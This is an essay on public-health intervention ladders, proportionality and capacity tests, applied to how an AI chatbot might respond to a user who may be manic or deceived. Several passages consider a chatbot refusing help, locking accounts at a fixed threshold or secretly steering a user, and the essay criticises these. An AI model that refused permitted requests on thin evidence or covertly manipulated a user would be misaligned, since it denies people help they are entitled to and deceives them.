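# Intervention ladders and proportionality: matching the response to the evidence that a person is impaired

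## What are intervention ladders and proportionality?

An intervention ladder ranks possible responses to a problem from least to most intrusive, and each higher step, or rung, needs more justification than the one below. A response is more intrusive the more it interferes with a person's choices, privacy or relationships. Giving people information is typically a low rung, and taking an option away from them is typically a high one. The idea comes from public health, where governments must decide how hard to press people who smoke, overeat or decline a vaccine. The related legal principle of proportionality requires a measure to suit its aim, intrude no more than necessary and have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks.

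Both ideas were developed for state action, but companies that run AI chatbots now face a similar problem. In a long conversation, a user may show signs of impairment, a reduced ability to understand, weigh or act on information, which may be lasting or may pass after a night's sleep. These signs are often faint. Possible responses range from answering as usual, to asking a question or suggesting a delay, to refusing help or alerting somebody else. A company could draw one line between users it treats as sound of mind and users it does not, or it could match the response to the strength of the evidence, rung by rung. The second approach raises difficulties that designers of a public policy ladder can ignore.

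### The Nuffield ladder

The best-known ladder appears in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007), a report on when the state may act to keep people healthy. The Council is a British body that examines ethical questions in biology and medicine. In *Beyond the ‘nanny state’*, Calman (2009) writes that the work began in January 2006, when the Council set up an expert working party that included him. The ladder has eight rungs, listed here from the bottom up.

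| Rung | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Do nothing, or simply monitor | Setting no speed limit for vehicles |
| Provide information | Campaigns to encourage walking |
| Enable choice | A free programme for people who want to stop smoking |
| Guide choice by changing the default | A restaurant serves a healthier side dish as standard, with chips on request |
| Guide choice through incentives | Tax breaks on bicycles for travel to work |
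| Guide choice through disincentives | Taxes on cigarettes |
| Restrict choice | Removing unhealthy ingredients from foods |
| Eliminate choice | Compulsory isolation of patients with infectious diseases |

The higher an intervention is on the ladder, the stronger its justification has to be. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the public is likely to accept a more intrusive policy only if it will clearly produce the desired effect and that effect compares well with the loss of liberty. Financial considerations also matter. The bottom rung needs justification too, because a government that sets no speed limit has made a choice, and people may die as a result. The Council intended the ladder for comparing options and warned against using it as a formula. It did not think a policy's rung could show by itself whether the policy was right.

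Vaccination shows how this comparison works in practice. A state can leave vaccination voluntary, pay people to accept it, or penalise those who refuse without an exemption. The Council based its choice among these on how dangerous the disease and the vaccine were, how serious a threat the disease posed to the whole population, and whether pressure would achieve more than a voluntary scheme. It thought penalties easier to justify for a disease as contagious and serious as smallpox, or where eradication of a serious disease was within reach. For routine childhood vaccination in Britain, it did not doubt that vaccines work, but it found the evidence on whether pressure would achieve more complex and limited, and concluded that the country should keep its voluntary system.

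For seat belts, by contrast, information campaigns had limited success, and use became nearly universal only when the law required it. The Council reasoned that the public accepted the law because the restriction was small and the benefit obvious. It doubted that the same reasoning would apply to cycle helmets, which are more of a nuisance to wear.

### The state as steward

The ladder rests on a theory of what a state owes the people who live in it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics began with John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in which Mill held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, never for the adult's own good alone. Mill still allowed people to reason with the person, persuade him or plead with him. He also limited his principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties", and accepted that children and others who need care may need protection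 from their own actions.

The Council kept Mill's principle but judged that it was not enough on its own. A government cannot get every resident's consent to a clean-air rule. Information helps people most when they have the education and means to use it, so a state that only informs may widen the health gap between rich and poor. And people barely choose many of the habits that look like choices. The Council therefore described the state as a steward, with a duty to provide conditions in which people can be healthy, reduce health inequalities, help people overcome addictions, and take special care of children and other vulnerable people. In pursuing these goals, the state must not coerce adults into healthy lives. It must also minimize any measure that has neither the consent of each person affected nor a mandate from a fair public procedure, and avoid intrusions that offend important personal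 values.

The Council did not rank the goals and constraints, and it expected them to conflict. When they do, policy makers should look for the option that achieves the goal with the least loss of freedom, and the ladder helps them find it. The Council distinguished stewardship from paternalism, which is interference with a person against his will on the ground that he will be better off. It objected that paternalism gives too little weight to whether anyone has authorised the interference.

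Three years later, *Healthy Lives, Healthy People* (2010), a White Paper (a formal statement of planned policy) from the Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition government, reproduced all eight rungs as a guide to public health in England. Ministers complained that people usually presented the question as a choice between intrusive intervention and none. They promised to use the least intrusive approach that would achieve the desired effect, and to prefer the rungs that enable and guide choice. They would start with voluntary agreements with business, and would consider "moving up" to regulation if companies had not kept their commitments after an agreed time. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics welcomed the plan, but its director, Hugh Whittall, said the harm from heavy drinking already obliged the government to take tougher measures.

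*Snakes and ladders* argues that the ladder is likely to produce poor decisions, and *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that it counts every intervention as reducing autonomy. Researchers still use the ladder. *Design and validation of a bioethical assessment instrument for public health policies* presents a questionnaire that grades how coercive policies are on the Nuffield scale, and *The ethics of community water fluoridation*, a literature review, found ten studies that had used the Nuffield report to judge fluoridation.

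### The four parts of proportionality

A ladder sets out options in order. Proportionality is a test for choosing among them, and courts have given it a fairly settled form. In the United Kingdom the standard version comes from *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)*, a case of 2013. The Supreme Court applied it again in 2025, when it upheld sanctions on Eugene Shvidler against the complaint that they interfered with his family life and property, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects* (2025). A court asks four questions:

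- **Legitimate aim.** Is the aim important enough to justify interfering with a fundamental right?
- **Suitability.** Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
- **Necessity.** Could a less intrusive measure have been used without compromising the aim?
- **Balance.** Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the interests of the community?

Compulsory isolation of a patient, the example on the ladder's top rung, shows how these tests apply. Protecting other people from a grave infection is an important aim. Isolation is suitable only if the disease passes from person to person. It fails the necessity test if supervised treatment at home would protect others equally well. Even if nothing milder would work, isolation could still fail on balance if it meant confining someone for a year to prevent a few mild illnesses. The balance test can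 therefore rule out even the mildest effective measure, which would pass the necessity test.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics used a similar three-part test, which it explicitly linked to the ladder. It begins with a "balancing test" to decide whether the goal is important enough to justify considering a given means at all, then applies the usual tests of suitability and necessity.

In medical ethics and public health, necessity is known as the principle of the least restrictive alternative. It requires choosing, from the measures that would achieve the aim, the one that restricts the person least. *Spoonful of honey or a gallon of vinegar*, an article on vaccinating healthcare workers against COVID-19, states it as a rule for choosing between two interventions that both deal effectively with the problem. A leaflet is less restrictive than quarantine, but the principle gives no reason to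 prefer the leaflet if it will not contain the outbreak. It is also not always obvious which of two effective measures restricts a person less, and *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means* is about this difficulty.

### Whose harm, and who decides

The justification for a measure depends heavily on whether it protects the person himself or somebody else. Mill's principle permits force to prevent harm to others, whether or not the person who poses the danger is thinking clearly. The case for isolating a patient with a dangerous infection is therefore no weaker if he understands his condition perfectly. *Mixed‐methods exploration of views on choice in a university asymptomatic COVID‐19 testing* points out that infections raise special issues because they spread, and the top rungs of the Nuffield ladder rely heavily on this fact. Even so, the Nuffield Council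 on Bioethics treated harm to others as usually necessary to justify coercion but not always sufficient, since the financial or social costs of intervening may be too high.

When the harm would fall on the person himself, the case for interfering depends mostly on his state of mind. Competent adults may give away their money, join an austere religious order or climb dangerous mountains, and a liberal state will at most try to talk them out of it. Mill considered a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thought, a bystander may seize him and turn him back, because the man does not wish to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him choose, unless he is delirious or too excited to reflect. Philosophers now call a related view soft paternalism. In the Council's summary, a soft paternalist accepts interference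 that helps to determine whether a person is acting voluntarily and with knowledge of the facts, while a hard paternalist may accept interference even when the person is doing so.

Lawyers and doctors approach the same issue through decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Someone may be able to choose his lunch but not to weigh up the sale of his house, and may recover the second ability by the following week. In law, capacity usually determines who decides. English law presumes that an adult has capacity until someone establishes otherwise. The final answer is yes or no, because a surgeon, for example, needs to know whose consent counts.

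Impairment is a broader idea than legal incapacity, and it comes in degrees. A tired or frightened man is somewhat impaired but nearly always keeps his legal capacity. There are therefore many cases in which nobody has the right to overrule him, but a friend would still be wise to ask whether he is all right. The lower rungs of a ladder suit these cases well because giving information, asking a question or offering help leaves the decision with him.

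### From a population to one person

Officials can set a cigarette tax without assessing any particular smoker. They need to know roughly how many people smoke, how many will quit at a given price and how much the tax will cost those who continue. The tax slightly wrongs any smokers who are fully informed and content with their habit, but the health benefit to other smokers may outweigh that wrong. A democratic vote can authorise the tax without each smoker's consent.

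Much of this no longer holds when the ladder applies to one person. Whoever decides must judge how likely the person is to be impaired, how bad the outcome would be if he is, and how intrusive each response would be for him. If he is well, he alone bears the burden of a mistake, which would otherwise be spread thinly over a population. A private company also lacks the mandate that the stewardship model requires where individual consent is missing, and a user's agreement to its terms of service is a poor substitute. The rungs need rethinking too, because the Nuffield ladder measures only interference with choice. Calling a man's sister removes none of his options, but he may mind it far more than having a request refused.

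An invented case illustrates the difficulty. An adult talks to a chatbot most evenings for ten days. He mentions that he hardly sleeps. Some days later he writes that he has been chosen for a mission, but does not explain who chose him or what the mission is. On the tenth day he asks for help moving his own savings. He has not said how much money there is or where it is going, and he has said nothing about hurting himself or anyone else.

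A psychiatrist would notice this combination, because a reduced need for sleep, an inflated sense of one's own importance and reckless use of money are all recognised signs of mania, a state of abnormally raised mood and energy in which people can ruin themselves within days. But the man has said only that he hardly sleeps, which is also true of people with a new baby, a run of night shifts or ordinary insomnia. Churches, aid agencies, armies and video games all send people on missions. People move their savings to earn more interest or to put down a deposit on a house. A man whose church has just accepted him for a year's work abroad might well lie awake with nerves, speak of his mission and put his finances in order before he leaves. The three signs seem to strengthen one another if we assume he is ill, but they fit this explanation equally well.

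Another possibility is that a swindler recruited him for the "mission" and told him where to send the money. In that case he could be thinking clearly but relying on false information. He would pass a test for mental illness alone and still lose his savings.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended that policy makers combine the first two judgements, likelihood and severity, by treating risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the severity of its impact. On that view, a one-in-ten chance of losing £50,000 and an even chance of losing £10,000 are the same risk, £5,000. But this figure is not enough to decide which rung to use for one person, because the probability also determines how likely the intrusion is to fall on somebody who is well. A company that refused help in every case of the first kind would refuse nine people with nothing wrong for each one it protected, compared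 with one in cases of the second kind. Severity depends on facts that the man has not supplied, such as whether this is all he has and whether he could reverse the transfer.

Now suppose the company uses a single threshold for overriding users, set at a 50 per cent probability of impairment. The chatbot helps everyone below the threshold without comment, and it refuses to discuss money with anyone above it and locks their account. On the ninth evening it puts the man's probability at 45 per cent. On the tenth he uses one more ambiguous phrase and the estimate rises to 55. His treatment changes completely, although the company has learned very little new about him. Users at 5 and 45 per cent get the same response, as do users at 55 and 95. Estimates from conversation are also likely to waver from day to day, and if his moves back and forth across the threshold, his account will lock and unlock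 each time.

Changing the threshold only changes which people are treated wrongly. At 20 per cent the company would lock out many missionaries and new fathers, while at 90 per cent it would help people who are very probably ill to empty their accounts. Most of the hard cases lie between those figures, and under this rule the company can only do nothing or lock the person out.

A ladder gives the chatbot more ways to respond in doubtful cases. It might ask where the money is going and whether he feels tired, because people in a manic state often don't feel tired. It might mention that some transfers can't be reversed. If his answers are worrying, it might suggest waiting two days or talking to someone he trusts. With stronger evidence still, it might decline to help with the transfer but keep talking to him. He could still make the transfer in his bank's app, so a chatbot mostly can't use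 the top rung of the Nuffield ladder, though a bank could block the payment.

A ladder still has cut-offs, but each one separates two neighbouring responses, so a small error in the estimate leads to only a small error in the response. The lower rungs, such as asking a question, can also improve the estimate. If the man replies that he flies to Malawi with his church on the fourteenth and wants his savings in an account he can use from there, answering has taken him half a minute, and the chatbot can move back down the ladder and help him.

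## Can interventions be ranked, and must the mildest be tried first?

The bioethicist Angus Dawson argues in *Snakes and ladders* that the rungs of the Nuffield ladder lack the fixed order a ladder needs. He thinks some are in the wrong place and others are impossible to tell apart. He also thinks the Nuffield report contradicts itself, because its stated values include fairness and effectiveness as well as liberty, but it ranks policies by liberty alone. He was writing about governments. When a chatbot has to decide how to treat one man, some of Dawson's objections become more serious and others barely matter.

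### The order of the rungs

The bottom rung is to do nothing or simply monitor. Dawson objects that these are not the same, since watching for outbreaks can take a lot of work, and he suggests that doing nothing may be the ground on which the ladder stands. The two differ even more when the response concerns one person. Officials who count flu cases learn almost nothing about any individual. To monitor the man who wants to move his savings, a chatbot would have to store his remark about sleep, connect it with the mission he mentioned some days later, and keep updating an estimate of whether he is ill. That removes none of his options, but many people would mind it more than a general warning about fraud, so monitoring belongs above general information on a ladder for individuals.

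Dawson's next example is the cycle lane, which the Nuffield ladder places under enabling choice, one rung above information. A lane may cost more than a leaflet, but it restricts nobody and gives cyclists an option they lacked. He is right, but the order of these two rungs matters little in public policy, because neither measure takes away much liberty and a government can choose between them on price and results.

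In a conversation, offering help is more intrusive than giving information because of what it implies about the person. Suppose the man asks how to transfer money. If the chatbot offers him the number of a mental-health helpline, he loses no options, but the offer implies that he may be ill. If it instead tells him that some transfers are hard to reverse, he learns only about bank transfers.

Incentives and disincentives are harder to order. Dawson sees no reason why taxing tobacco should be more problematic than paying smokers to quit, since both push people away from smoking. He doubts that an ordinary tobacco tax interferes with liberty at all, because smokers remain free to buy cigarettes. He makes an exception for a tax too high for an average person to pay.

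Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, give an extreme case of that exception. A tax of a million per cent on sugary drinks would raise the price of a drink to $30,000, which amounts to a ban. They also compare a tax on large sugary drinks that applies only in the poorest areas with a nationwide ban that would prevent as much obesity. The ban stands higher on the ladder, but the tax burdens the people who are worst off, so the ban may be the lesser wrong. The type of measure therefore doesn't determine how intrusive it is. Asking a man to wait a month is more intrusive than asking him to wait two hours, although both are the same type of request.

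A chatbot can attach conditions to its help, though it can't impose taxes or offer subsidies. For example, it might offer to help with the transfer once the man has talked to his sister. It is unclear whether this is an incentive or a penalty, a question psychiatrists have thought about more than public health officials have.

### Offers, threats and the psychiatric ladder

Mental health staff often want a reluctant patient to accept treatment, and they have many ways of pressing him short of force. In 2008 George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum, both psychiatrists, arranged these pressures in order. *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive*, a philosophical critique of their scheme, calls it the most influential model in the field. It has five steps:

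1. **Persuasion.** The doctor argues for the treatment.
2. **Interpersonal leverage.** She uses the relationship, for example by letting the patient see that a refusal would disappoint her.
3. **Inducement.** She offers him something extra if he agrees.
4. **Threat.** She tells him he will be worse off if he refuses.
5. **Compulsion.** The law forces the treatment on him.

The first four steps work through the patient's own decision, while compulsion overrides it.

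The same words can be an inducement or a threat. *Treatment pressures and ‘coercion’* (2017) classes a proposal as a threat if refusing it leaves the person below a moral baseline, meaning what he is owed in any case. Suppose a nurse tells a patient that he can leave the hospital only if he takes his medication. If he came in voluntarily, he has a right to leave, and she is threatening to take that away. If a court has committed him for six weeks and then allows leave if he takes his medication, she is offering him something he did not have.

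A penalty is worse than a reward when it takes away something the person has a claim to, which partly answers Dawson's puzzle about incentives and disincentives. But people can still disagree about what he has a claim to. If a chatbot company helps every other adult with bank transfers, withholding that help until the man calls his sister is a threat. If the company normally helps no one with transfers but makes an exception for users who have talked the matter over, the condition is an offer. Smokers and finance ministers will not agree on the baseline price of a cigarette, so Dawson's objection still holds for cigarette taxes.

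The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whose theory underlies the psychiatric scheme, added that a threat coerces only if it leaves no reasonable alternative, so a cashier who empties the till because somebody threatens to take her sandwich has not been coerced. *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* argues that this account is too narrow, starting with the example of a gangster who asks a grocer for cheap apples. The gangster means no harm and makes no threat, but the grocer knows his reputation and sells below the market price out of fear.

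The authors then describe Alex, a man with schizophrenia whose mother has brought him to a hospital. He wants to go home, and the psychiatrist has no legal grounds to keep him. In one version, a security guard leads Alex to a room with a restraint bench like the one staff once strapped him to. The psychiatrist tells him she really thinks he should stay for a while, and he looks at the bench and agrees. In the other version, a friendly nurse waits with him in an ordinary consulting room, and the psychiatrist uses the same words. The authors hold that Alex was coerced in the first version because he had good reason to believe that refusing would lead to force, even though the psychiatrist used only persuasion, the lowest step.

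If a user knows that the company running a chatbot can lock his account or alert the police, a gentle suggestion to see a doctor may sound like a warning. Most people can close a chat window, and few depend on a chatbot as an inpatient depends on a ward, so users will usually feel less pressure than inpatients do. The pressure will be stronger for a lonely user who has come to rely on the conversations. A company could reduce the pressure by stating plainly that nothing will happen if the user ignores the suggestion, provided that this is true.

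Professionals disagree about the steps as well. *Clinical Relevance of Informal Coercion in Psychiatric Treatment*, a systematic review, describes both the five-step scheme and one with nine steps. *Persuasion or coercion?* reports on focus groups with 227 mental health professionals in nine countries. Some participants rejected the idea that persuasion was coercion. In *Different forms of informal coercion in psychiatry*, some staff used their relationship with a patient almost constantly, while others thought this was wrong. They saw no harm in offering an extra cigarette or a coffee, but found it very problematic to bargain with treatment or support.

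Researchers have also questioned whether compulsion belongs at the top of the ladder. For *Is the continuum of coercion in psychiatry really a continuum?*, Golay, Silva and colleagues (2024) surveyed 456 psychiatric patients, most of them in hospitals in French-speaking Switzerland. They asked whether patients had ever undergone compulsory measures, and whether anyone had made their money, housing, criminal charges or access to their children depend on treatment. About 59 per cent had experienced compulsion, 23 per cent had been pressured over housing, and 7 per cent over their children. In the researchers' statistical model, all four kinds of pressure ranked as more severe than compulsion, and pressure over children ranked as the most severe.

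The result is weaker than it sounds because the model treats a measure as more severe the fewer people report it, and the patients never rated how bad each experience was. Patients without children, for example, could not report pressure over custody, which alone would make it rarer. The data do show that patients who had met one of these pressures had usually undergone compulsion too, while most patients who had undergone compulsion reported no such pressure. A threat to take away someone's children may well feel worse than a week on a locked ward, but finding out would require a survey that asked patients how bad each experience was.

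### Liberty and the other values

Dawson's larger complaint is that the Nuffield report treats the value of liberty in two ways that he can't see how to combine. Under the report, a higher rung needs a stronger justification, which he reads as an instruction to stay as low as possible. Policy makers must also weigh health, social and economic benefits against the loss of freedom, which he reads as making liberty one consideration among many. He concludes that the ladder should be abandoned if liberty is only one value, and *Snakes and ladders* recommends it only to libertarians.

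This seems overstated. A measure that takes away more liberty needs a larger benefit to justify it, and somebody who holds several values can accept that without contradiction. The philosopher Morten Byskov gives a similar reply in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*. He suggests that officials can consider effectiveness, fairness and well-being first, then apply the rule by choosing the less restrictive of two measures that do equally well on those counts.

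Dawson's practical worry is harder to answer. People who use a ladder attend to the one thing it measures. His example is a country where drinking is rising. Health education may make no difference. A higher price may work, but it takes a larger share of a poor drinker's income. Shorter opening hours and fewer places of sale are higher on the ladder, yet they might work better and spread the burden more evenly. An official who tried the mildest measures first would come to them late. Dawson would replace the ladder with a sound engineer's mixing desk, where each slider is a value and moving one means adjusting others. The comparison is accurate, but it doesn't help an official decide how much weight to give each value.

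Even liberty on its own is difficult to measure. Byskov separates counting a person's options from asking which of them matter. He imagines two rules for a man who carries an infection. One keeps him from work, and the other keeps him from both work and his friends. The first is milder if we only count options. But isolation is far harder on a disabled person whose relatives look after her than on someone who can look after himself, and counting options doesn't show this. For the man with the savings, a refusal may mean only five minutes in his bank's app. If it makes him miss the payment that secures his place in Malawi, he loses a year he cares about. The chatbot can't tell which from the refusal alone, so it would have to ask.

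The Nuffield ladder also assumes that people are most autonomous when others leave them alone. Paul Griffiths and Caroline West, in *A balanced intervention ladder*, propose a two-sided ladder on which a measure can add to autonomy or reduce it. They argue that some interventions add to autonomy even on Mill's view of liberty as freedom from interference. In Byskov's example, a subsidy lets a poor family choose a vaccine it could not otherwise afford, and the family can still refuse it.

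When a person may be impaired, which side of the ladder a step belongs on can depend on the fact that is in doubt. A two-day pause may leave the man with a decision he will later recognise as his own if he is manic, but if he is well, it lets a stranger hold up his plans. The chatbot can't place the pause on either side until it knows whether he is ill, which is what it was trying to find out. The two-sided ladder also offers an excuse to anybody who overrules a person, because they can claim to be restoring his true autonomy. A company would be safer with steps that help him in both cases. Telling him which transfers he can cancel, for example, puts him in a better position to decide what to do, whether he is manic, deceived or well.

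Paetkau (2024), in *Ladders and stairs*, uses the case of vaccine hesitancy among healthcare workers to criticise the ladder. He argues that its emphasis on personal responsibility and individual behaviour change draws attention away from the social conditions that shape people's health, so officials overlook measures that might have worked. He proposes an "intervention stairway" that includes these wider factors. Warwick Business School's *Blame game* makes the same criticism of nudging, citing BP's costly campaign to have individuals track their own carbon footprints.

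Paetkau's objection applies well to chatbots. Asking, warning, delaying and refusing are all things a company does to one user. A bank could instead hold every large first payment to a new recipient for a day, without judging anyone's state of mind. A chatbot company could train its product not to flatter people who announce that they have been chosen. Such measures have drawbacks too, since a universal delay also affects the great majority who are well. Paetkau's argument shows that the list of interventions is too short, which a company can fix by adding to it, but not that the existing rungs are in the wrong order.

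His point about responsibility applies more strongly when people are impaired. CEBM, the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine at Oxford, observes that a policy's position on the ladder also reflects how much a person must do to benefit from it. A smoke-free pub protects customers who never think about smoke, while a health warning helps only people who read it and act on it. Impaired people are less able to do that, so a chatbot's gentlest responses may work worst for the users who most need help. This is a reason to doubt that a chatbot should always try the gentlest response first.

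### Must milder measures fail first?

The principle of the least restrictive alternative began in American mental health law, and writers on public health have since used it in two senses. Lawrence Gostin, an American scholar of health law, says officials should first set the aim and then choose the least intrusive measure that can best achieve it, though they need not accept a less effective one. Ross Upshur, a Canadian physician and ethicist, uses the principle to set the order in which measures are tried. NCCHPP's *Principles for the Justification of Public Health Intervention* (2016), a summary of his framework by a Canadian public health centre, puts education and discussion before prohibition, regulation or incarceration, and allows more coercive methods "only when less coercive methods have failed".

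Authors slip from one sense to the other. *Spoonful of honey or a gallon of vinegar* states the rule as a choice between two effective measures, then requires officials to show that less intrusive measures are ineffective before they consider stronger ones. *Vaccine mandates for healthcare workers beyond COVID-19* describes a proposal to consider "or" implement a series of milder policies before a mandate. The difference is large because a committee can consider a policy in an afternoon but may need a year to try one out.

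Under Gostin's version, the chatbot looks for a mild response that would keep the man with the savings from losing his money through illness or deceit. It may decline at once if the evidence is strong and questions are unlikely to help. Under Upshur's version, it first asks questions, informs him and suggests a delay, and it declines only when those steps have failed.

Dawson objects to both. Against Gostin, he argues that anybody who wants a harsher measure can change the aim. If the aim is for the man to know that he can't reverse the transfer, one sentence telling him so is enough. But if the aim is that no ill user should ever lose money, the company must refuse everyone who sounds tired. A company can limit this weakness by writing down the aim before it looks at possible responses, and by asking whether the aim is reasonable, which is the first test of proportionality.

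Dawson also calls Gostin's version trivial, on the grounds that nobody would want more restriction than the aim requires. This underrates convenience and the fear of blame as motives for restriction. A company may worry more about one lawsuit over lost savings than about refusing a thousand users for no good reason. It then has a motive to restrict far more than the aim requires, and Gostin's rule forbids this.

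Dawson argues, against Upshur, that a fixed sequence gives liberty priority over every other value and commits officials to one failure after another while people are harmed. The dispute over trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease, is an example. In Allen and Selgelid's account, David Resnik argued that bans might be unnecessary because education and labelling might work equally well. James Wilson and Dawson replied that people would very probably die while officials waited to find out whether they did.

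Allen and Selgelid accept that these deaths matter, but they point out that the principle of the least restrictive alternative does not take them into account, because it compares only measures that work equally well, where nothing is lost by choosing the milder one. In their example, an education campaign produces 10 units of benefit at a cost of 1, and quarantine produces 20 at a cost of 10. Education has the better ratio of benefit to cost, but quarantine has the larger surplus, 10 against 9. The principle doesn't apply to this choice because the two measures are not equally effective.

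The principle also gives no guidance for cases where nobody knows how effective the milder measure is. In an influential framework, the bioethicist James Childress and his colleagues put the burden of justification on whoever wants to use force. That person must have reasons to believe force is necessary, but in many contexts need not try the alternatives first and see them fail. Allen and Selgelid doubt that either side should carry the burden, because a person who recommends delay must also justify the harm that delay allows. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics likewise warns against treating poor evidence as an automatic reason to do nothing.

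Upshur's sequence is faster to follow in a conversation than in a ministry. A government may need years to learn that a leaflet has failed, while a chatbot can ask a question and get an answer in half a minute. But officials can count smokers after a campaign, whereas a chatbot that suggested waiting two days usually can't see whether the man then opened his bank's app, so it may wrongly take his silence as a sign that he waited.

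Skipping rungs is justified when waiting would probably do more harm than the intrusion it might avoid. The clearest case is imminent danger. If a user writes that he means to end his life tonight, the chatbot should go straight to emergency help and to people who can be with him, and leave general advice about low mood for later. The same reasoning applies when a payment will leave a user's account within minutes and can never be recovered, or when a milder step has no prospect of working because the user has already dismissed it or a swindler has told him how to answer. Urgency does not make up for weak evidence in any of these cases. If a danger is grave but unlikely, the chatbot may need to ask one direct question immediately.

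The chatbot may also use more than one rung of the ladder at once. Allen and Selgelid argue that requiring the least intrusive measure makes sense only when choosing among measures with the same specific purpose. A health service may both quarantine people to stop a disease from spreading and give medicine to those who have it. Similarly, a chatbot may decline to help with a transfer, give the number of the bank's fraud team and keep talking, because each of these serves a different purpose.

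### How well mild measures work

The case for trying the mildest measure first is stronger if mild measures often work. The best-studied ones are nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing options or changing prices much. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, in *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), combined results from more than 200 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person who received a nudge did better than about 67 per cent of those who did not. Changing the structure of a choice, such as by setting a new default, worked better than giving people information.

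Mertens and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for successful trials to be published and failed ones to go unpublished. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). Their correction reduced the average effect to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. An effect of that size means the average nudged person does better than about 52 per cent of people who were not nudged, compared with 50 per cent if nudges had no effect. The correction depends on a statistical model of the missing studies, and even with an average near zero, some nudges could work well while many do nothing.

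Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of this problem in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) by obtaining every trial, published or not, run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test such measures for government. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what officials hoped by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

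A gain of 1.4 percentage points can be very worthwhile for a government that only has to reword a letter, because 14,000 more people respond for every million who receive it. It is poor protection for one man who is about to lose his savings, since a measure of that strength would change the outcome for about one person in seventy. The comparison is rough, because none of these averages describes people in a manic state and a conversation, unlike a letter, can respond to what a person says. The figures are still a reason not to rely on a nudge when the evidence of danger is already strong. They are a weaker reason not to ask a question, because the answer is useful even if the question changes nobody's mind.

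### Five dimensions of intrusiveness

As Allen and Selgelid explain, the framework by Childress and colleagues sets separate duties for different kinds of intrusion instead of using a single scale of liberty. Officials should restrict autonomy and intrude on privacy as little as they can, and reveal confidential facts only to people who need them. A company could similarly compare its chatbot's responses on five dimensions: which options a response removes, what information it discloses to others, how open it is, how easily the person can reverse it, and how long it lasts.

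Suppose the chatbot suspects that the man is ill and considers two responses. One is a hidden nudge, in which it gives vague answers about transfers, recommends a savings account that locks his money away, and leaves out the quickest way to pay, all without telling him why. The other is an open refusal, in which it tells him that it won't help him move a large sum tonight, explains its concern, and invites him to correct it.

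| Dimension | Hidden nudge | Open refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Options removed | None formally, though he may never hear of the quickest route | The chatbot's help, but his bank's app still works |
| Information disclosed | Nothing to other people | Nothing to other people |
| Openness | He does not know about it | He knows about it and knows the reason |
| Reversibility | He can't object to something he has not noticed | He can explain himself and get help the same evening |
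| Duration | As long as the suspicion lasts, perhaps weeks | Until he gives a good answer or the night is over |

The Nuffield ladder would place the nudge well below the refusal, because guiding a choice ranks lower than restricting it. But the nudge does better on only the first of the five dimensions. One response is plainly milder than another if it is no worse on any dimension and better on at least one, and neither response passes that test. To rank them, the company has to decide how much each dimension matters.

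Openness should count heavily when the company may be wrong about the person, as it often will be. If the man is going to Malawi with his church, an open refusal lets him say so and correct the mistake. With a hidden nudge, he will probably conclude that the chatbot is bad at banking, and it will go on treating him as ill. A restaurant that serves salad by default is different because anyone can still order the chips on the menu.

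The nudge has an advantage over a refusal. A frightened or suspicious man may take a refusal as an insult and end the conversation, and the chatbot then loses any chance to help him. But if he later discovers that it was secretly steering him, he will have good reason to distrust everything else it told him.

The company's third choice is to suggest openly that he wait two days and leave the decision to him. The company would remove no option and tell nobody else anything, and he could ignore the suggestion as soon as he had read it. The suggestion is better than the hidden nudge on three of the five dimensions and no worse on the other two, so it is the milder response however the company weighs them. It might work less well on a man who ignores advice, but the company would then have to show that secrecy made enough difference to justify deceiving him.

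## Should the test of capacity become stricter as the stakes rise?

The top rungs of an intervention ladder take a decision away from the person who will bear its consequences, usually on the legal ground that he lacks decision-making capacity. Understanding, memory and judgement come in degrees, so somebody has to decide how much of each is enough. Since the 1980s, lawyers, doctors and philosophers have disagreed about whether that threshold should depend on what the person stands to lose.

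### The sliding scale

In 1982 a US presidential commission on medical ethics published *Making Health Care Decisions*, a report on informed consent. Its chapter *Capacity and Voluntariness* treats a finding of incapacity as a balance between protecting a patient's well-being and respecting his right to run his own life. The commission thought doctors may require less ability and check for it less closely when little depends on a decision, but need to be more certain of the patient's ability when a lot does. The same patient might therefore be capable of deciding about a minor medicine but not about the amputation of a gangrenous limb.

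The Commission held that doctors should presume a patient has capacity, though a serious disagreement over an important decision may be a reason to look more closely. If he understands his situation and reasons soundly about it, they should accept his choice. The Commission rejected the simpler rule of accepting any preference, because it would leave a patient unprotected if he had misunderstood the facts. It also rejected judging him by whether he makes the correct choice, because that would let the assessor make the decision for him.

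Writers soon called this approach a sliding scale. Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin (2024), in *Risk and Capacity*, describe two versions. Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum imagined a movable fulcrum, so that the ability a patient needs rises smoothly with the ratio of risk to benefit. James Drane, whose slogan was "The greater the risk, the stricter the standard", preferred three separate tiers. As Mellgard and Gligorov explain in *Complexity, not Severity*, a patient need only be aware of his situation to meet the lowest standard, which applies to low-risk treatments that will keep him alive. The highest standard applies to choices that are potentially harmful and go against standard practice, and requires him to understand and appreciate what his decision implies. The middle tier covers the decisions in between.

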